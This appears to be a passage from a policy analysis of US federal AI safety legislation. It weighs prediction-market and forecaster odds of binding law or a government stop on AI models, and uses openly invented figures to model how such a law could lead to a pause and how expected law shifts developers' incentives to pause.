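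The Institute for Security and Technology made a similar criticism of OpenAI's June proposal, which specified pre-emption in far more detail than the tests and assessors that everything else depended on. Congress could fix this fairly easily by keeping each state requirement in force until its federal replacement is working, but the FRONTIER Act has no such clause.

Amodei wants to go further. In November he argued that a federal law should set a floor that states could exceed in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it caused. Mowshowitz, who quotes these passages in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed and would accept only the narrowest pre-emption of matters the federal law already covers. OpenAI has been less definite. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (July 2026), Lehane described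 state laws as a path towards a national standard, and in September he said OpenAI would keep supporting them until Congress acted.

The sponsors can reasonably answer that many Republicans will not vote for federal regulation unless it limits the states, so a bill without pre-emption might never pass. In return, the country would get injunctions, adequacy assessments and an emergency power that no state has. The bill may also leave states more room to regulate than its critics fear. A state law that simply banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models, as SB 1047 would have done, is arguably not about transparency, audits or incident reports. California could try to pass such a law again, and a court would have to decide whether federal law pre-empted it.

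## Forecasts of binding law and what they imply for a pause

Few forecasters expected Congress to pass a law like the FRONTIER Act in 2026. Most of their estimates from that spring and early summer put the chance of any new federal AI safety rule that year between 9% and 35%. Under their resolution criteria, most of the forecasting questions would be answered yes even if the law gave nobody the power to stop a model, so these figures don't measure the chance that the government will be able to pause AI.

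### The forecasts

On Metaculus, people submit probabilities and the site combines them, with no money at stake. On Polymarket and Kalshi, traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if the answer is yes, so a price of 28 cents implies roughly a 28% chance. Manifold works the same way but with play money.

The questions on whether the US would enact AI legislation in 2025 resolved no. The final forecast on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates …* was 1%, which is weak evidence of foresight because Congress presumably had little time left by then. Metaculus' *Will the US pass a federal bill on AI regulation* stood at 5% in January 2025, with almost a year to go, but only four people had answered. Polymarket's question drew 499 traders and about $110,000, according to Struct's *US enacts AI safety bill in 2025*. Orrery's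 *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025?* records that it resolved no.

An older question on Manifold was closer to the topic of a pause. It was posted after the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month halt to training, and it asked whether the US government would commit to legal limits on large training runs before 2025. Eighty people traded on it, and the answer was no.

Several forecasts have later deadlines. Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* had by far the most forecasters. Polymarket's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* and a similar Kalshi contract cover only statutes. ClearMarket, a site that collects market prices, recorded prices for both on 3 June 2026 in *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?* and *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?*. An earlier Metaculus forecast, which appears in *Will the community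 prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025), runs to the end of President Trump's term. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records).

| Event | Source | Date of forecast | Probability | Forecasters or money traded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI safety statute or executive order in 2026 | Metaculus | July 2026 | 21% | 820 forecasters |
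| US statute restricting AI by the end of 2026 | Polymarket | Mid-May 2026 | 28% | $98,173 |
| The same | Polymarket, from ClearMarket | 3 June 2026 | 9% | $99,437 |
| US statute restricting AI products by the end of 2026 | Kalshi, from ClearMarket | 3 June 2026 | 17% | $7,123 |
| US law, regulation or executive order mandating safety checks before 20 January 2029 | Metaculus | August 2025 | 35% | – |
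| US, UK or EU restricts an AI system's initial release on safety grounds | Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030, 75% by 2034 | Median expert |

These figures all date from July 2026 or earlier, so they predate OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, the companies' September calls for regulation and the midterm elections. The questions about 2026 also have little time left. If the 21% chance had been spread evenly over the rest of the year and nothing else had changed, about 3% would remain on 5 December. The real chance may be higher, because much has changed and a president can sign an executive order quickly.

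### What would count as yes

The RAND question required a statute that names AI and creates binding requirements. A transparency standard or a ban on one use would have qualified, but executive orders and agency regulations did not count. Forecasts of this kind can also exclude laws that touch on AI. Robinhood's *AI regulation becomes federal law in 2025* notes that its contract did not count the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which punishes people for publishing intimate images without consent, including images made with AI.

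An executive order can satisfy the Metaculus question for 2026. Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* reproduces the criteria, which call for at least one new safety requirement on private developers, based on a model's general capability. Mandatory incident reporting would count, but rules about a particular use or audience would not.

The executive order of 2 June probably does not meet this test, because the scheme it created is voluntary. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) nonetheless calls the order the administration's most significant step towards federal oversight of AI.

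Polymarket accepts any statute that forbids the creation or release of specific systems, limits training, limits use, or requires human oversight. A law requiring a person to approve any AI system's use of a nuclear weapon would arguably qualify, though it would not restrict any chatbot. The terms of Kalshi's rival contract, *AILEGISLATION*, omit human oversight but include limits on selling American AI products abroad or using foreign ones in the United States.

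The next table applies the four sets of criteria to some possible events, ignoring deadlines. The answers are interpretations of the published rules, and the people who settle each question might disagree.

| Event | RAND | Metaculus, 2026 | Polymarket | Kalshi | Could someone stop a dangerous model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal law requiring incident reports, like California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
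| Federal law banning AI companions for children | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The FRONTIER Act | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| Executive order requiring safety tests | No | Yes | No | No | Only if failing a test blocks release |
| The Commerce Department's June 2026 order | No | No | No | No | Yes, and it did |

The FRONTIER Act might not clearly settle the two betting markets, because it would not itself forbid any model but would let the commerce secretary forbid one later. The bill with the clearest power to order a stop could therefore pass with the market result in dispute, while a ban on chatbots for children would settle both markets easily.

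A market's title can differ even more from its resolution criteria. Polymarket's *AIデータセンターの一時停止は2027年以前に合格しましたか?*, a question about a moratorium on AI data centres, stood at 93% in May 2026. A ban on new construction anywhere in the United States is enough for it to resolve yes, so the 93% does not mean that a national halt was nearly certain. Under such a ban, companies could keep training models in the data centres they already have.

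Manifold's *When will a national law be in force in the US* is the question that best matches a legal power to stop a developer, but its prices are close to useless. To count, a law must require safety evaluation or licensing that could, in principle, keep a developer from training or deploying a model, and it must be in force, not merely signed.

### How much weight the prices bear

Only four people had traded on that Manifold question. Late in 2025, its prices implied a 69% chance that such a law would be in force before 2029 but only a 66% chance before 2030. The 2030 figure should have been at least as high, because anything that happens before 2029 also happens before 2030. The market also gave a 34% chance that the law would be in force before 2026, with only weeks left and no such bill close to passing. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?* (2026) explains that markets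 become more accurate with more bettors. A larger crowd would have corrected both errors quickly, because traders could have made a nearly risk-free profit from each.

Real-money markets on AI law have been thin too. Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* shows the Polymarket question at 30 cents in mid-May, with no trading that day and only $1,900 on offer. The price later fell seven points in a day on $151.51 of trading, according to Orrery. Between the mid-May and 3 June readings in the table, the price dropped from 28% to 9% while about $1,300 changed hands. The fall may have been justified, but one person with a modest sum could have caused it.

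Kalshi's price also fell that spring, from 32% in March (Solflare, *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*) to 17% on 3 June. That day, a trader could in theory have bought a yes contract on Polymarket for 9 cents and a no contract on Kalshi for 83 cents. The pair would have cost 92 cents and paid $1 if both questions resolved the same way, a return of almost 9% in seven months before fees. In a busy market, traders would close the gap to take that profit, but Kalshi's market had only $31 of trading in the previous day, so there was little to win.

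The trade is also risky because Kalshi and Polymarket use different criteria. If Congress barred the sale of American chatbots to a particular country, Kalshi could resolve yes and Polymarket no, and the trader would lose all 92 cents. If Congress required only human oversight, both halves of the bet would pay. The different criteria may explain part of the eight-point gap, but how much is unknown.

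Some of the traders are programs. In May, an automated account on Manifold raised its estimate for the Metaculus question from 12% to 45% after a language model searched the web. It relied partly on news that a Senate committee had approved the GUARD Act, which concerns chatbot disclosures and age checks. The question's criteria appear to exclude that bill because they rule out requirements aimed at a particular audience.

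Another Manifold question was whether a statute or final regulation would impose mandatory licensing or vetting on Mythos-class models in 2026. The market price implied about a 35% chance in June. One trader who bet against it estimated 15% to 18% because the rules excluded executive orders, the most likely outcome. The trader's estimate seems more reasonable than the market price. Among the figures for 2026, the forecast from 820 Metaculus forecasters deserves the most weight, though their question is one of the easiest to satisfy without creating a power to order a stop.

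### Stops that need no new law

Forecasters considered a stop under existing powers much more likely. In early July, just after the Commerce Department had lifted its order against Anthropic, Polymarket traders gave a 44% chance that the government would remove another major model from public use in 2026. Under the terms in Orrery's *US Government removes public access to another major AI model in 2026?* (2026), the removal can last any length of time and can result from a statute, an executive order, an export control or any other formal action. An order aimed at foreigners also counts if it leads a company to shut out everyone, as happened with Fable 5.

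With only $5,500 traded, 44% is a rough estimate. But it makes sense that it was higher than the price for a new statute, because one cabinet secretary can sign a letter in a day, while a statute has to pass both chambers of Congress. There was no public sign of a second such order by early December.

Forecasting questions about a government stop differ on whether complying with a government request counts. Manifold's *Will a government mandate restrict access to an OpenAI or xAI model* stood at 40% in June, with five traders, and excludes any restriction that a company accepts without a legal duty. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 later that month, at the government's request, would not count. Another Manifold question, on whether OpenAI would delay or withdraw a model, does count a delay made at the government's request. Including requests is more useful for forecasting a pause, because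 a company that fears an order may obey a request just as fully.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave even odds of a government restriction on a release by 2030. Those who expected one early thought Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos showed that AI already had dangerous abilities, and they saw the European Commission's powers under Article 93 as the earliest plausible trigger. Those who expected one late argued that voluntary restraint takes the place of government action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release. The Commerce Department issued its order two days after the survey closed, but the order did not count because Fable was already public and the question covered only initial releases.

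Traders could also bet on a company pausing its own work. Kalshi's *AIPAUSE* market resolves yes if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind pauses the training or development of any model, or any other AI research, for safety reasons. It stood at 10% on 3 June, with about $5,000 traded, according to ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* (2026). OpenAI's August pause appears to meet those terms easily. Events with a 10% chance do happen, so this does not prove the traders wrong, but it is a good reason not to assume that a low price rules an event out.

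The terms are also so loose that a company stopping one experiment for an afternoon might qualify. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024) set a much stricter condition, a pause before 2026 of all training runs above a certain size, and its 85 forecasters gave that a 2.5% chance.

### From a law to a pause

Suppose a dangerous model appears in 2029. A new federal law would lead to a pause only if Congress passes it in time, it contains a stop power, that power is in force when needed, and an official uses it. The table multiplies the chances of these four steps, using invented values.

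| Invented case | Law passes in time | Contains a stop power | In force when needed | An official uses it | Chance of a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 40% | 30% | 60% | 30% | 2.2% |
| Some law is certain | 100% | 30% | 60% | 30% | 5.4% |
| Any law has a stop power | 40% | 100% | 60% | 30% | 7.2% |
| Officials always use it | 40% | 30% | 60% | 100% | 7.2% |
| High values throughout | 80% | 70% | 90% | 60% | 30% |
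| Low values throughout | 20% | 15% | 50% | 20% | 0.3% |

The second row assumes that Congress is certain to pass an AI law, and the chance of a pause is still only about one in twenty. On these numbers, someone who wants the option of a pause would gain more by getting a stop power into whatever law passes than by making sure that a law passes. The third step depends on how the law is drafted. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would apply from the first day, so under that bill the 60% would be close to 100%. The fourth depends on who the officials are at the time and how much proof the law requires from them.

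The starting case is wrong if the four steps tend to happen together. An accident serious enough to make Congress act would also make Congress more likely to include a stop power and bring the law into force quickly, and make officials more willing to use that power. The next table divides the future into two hypothetical cases, one with such an accident and one without.

| Invented case | Law passes in time | Contains a stop power | In force when needed | An official uses it | All four |
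|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious accident (20% likely) | 80% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 40% |
| No serious accident (80% likely) | 30% | 20% | 55% | 15% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average | 40% | 30% | 60% | 30% | 8.5% |

The averages for the four steps are the same as the figures in the starting case, but the chance of a pause is 8.5%, and almost all of it comes from the accident. That is about four times the 2.2% someone would get by taking each step from a separate forecasting question and multiplying the answers.

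Multiplying the figures is correct if each is the chance of that step given that the earlier steps have happened. In this example those chances are 40%, 40%, 73% and 73%. The last is far above the 30% in the table because, if Congress has passed a law with a stop power and brought it into force, there has probably been an accident.

The 20% is invented too, but experts do take the possibility seriously. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. Multiplying the two medians gives about 16% by 2031, which is only a rough estimate.

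Forecasters have long connected accidents with pauses. In a 2023 workshop that Metaculus ran with the Future of Life Institute, one group described a scenario in which a terrorist cell uses AI to blackmail politicians in five countries, and the publicity pushes governments into a coordinated pause. Metaculus reported that participants were otherwise pessimistic about a US–China treaty and moderately pessimistic about companies slowing down together. Only five or six people answered each question, so the numerical forecasts are less useful than the scenario.

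Alarm about AI can affect policy even without a disaster. According to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), more powerful models frightened some federal officials and led the White House to reverse course and support some safety measures.

But an accident can also fail to raise the chances of a law, or even lower them. OpenAI's July breach led to letters from Congress, calls for regulation and a voluntary accord, but no statute by early December. Companies that pause voluntarily after an accident may persuade legislators that a law is unnecessary. A law passed only because of an accident would also come too late to prevent that accident, though it might prevent the next one.

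### How an expected law changes a company's reasons to wait

A company's guess about future law affects whether it pauses today. Suppose Northgate and Sable, the two invented developers, are in a close race, and Northgate is considering a six-month safety pause. If no law comes, Sable keeps going and gains six months on Northgate. If Congress makes both companies stop two months from now, Sable gains only two. If the probability that the law passes is *p*, Northgate expects to lose 6 × (1 − *p*) + 2 × *p* months.

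The expected loss is 5.6 months if *p* is 10%, 4 months if it is 50%, and 2.4 months if it is 90%. If Northgate is willing to lose up to four months, it pauses only when *p* is at least 50%. This supports the argument that a company loses less by pausing voluntarily when legislation is credible, and it fits Anthropic's complaint in February 2026 that slow government action had made its own promise harder to keep.

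The result reverses if the law exempts models that companies finished before it took effect. Suppose that Sable finishes a model in time and that selling it while everyone else waits is worth another five months. Northgate then loses seven months if there is a law, one more than if there is none. Its expected loss is 6 + *p* months, so the reason to rush grows stronger as a law becomes more likely.

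Exemptions like this are common because legislators dislike changing the rules for products already on sale. The EU's AI Act, for example, gives older models an extra year. A legislature that wanted companies to wait could also apply its safety requirements to existing models, or announce early that models finished after a certain date would get no exemption.

An expected law also makes some of the work done during a pause more valuable. A company that will soon need a licensed assessor's approval has to improve its security and testing anyway, so doing that work during a pause adds less to its total costs than it seems to. If no law is coming, the company has to justify the same work by fewer accidents, fewer lawsuits or a better reputation.

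Companies that don't want a law have a reason to show some restraint, because restraint may prevent one. On 6 May 2026, the price of a contract on whether Trump would order federal reviews of AI models before release fell by 18 points. Octagon's *Will Trump order pre-release federal review of AI models?*, whose explanation is machine-written, attributes the fall to news that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed voluntary testing agreements with the Commerce Department the day before. If traders reasoned this way, voluntary testing made a mandatory review look less necessary.

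Each successful voluntary pause is awkward for a company that wants a law, because it is evidence that the industry can manage without legislation. Anthropic has this problem because it delayed its own next model in November while asking Congress for binding rules.
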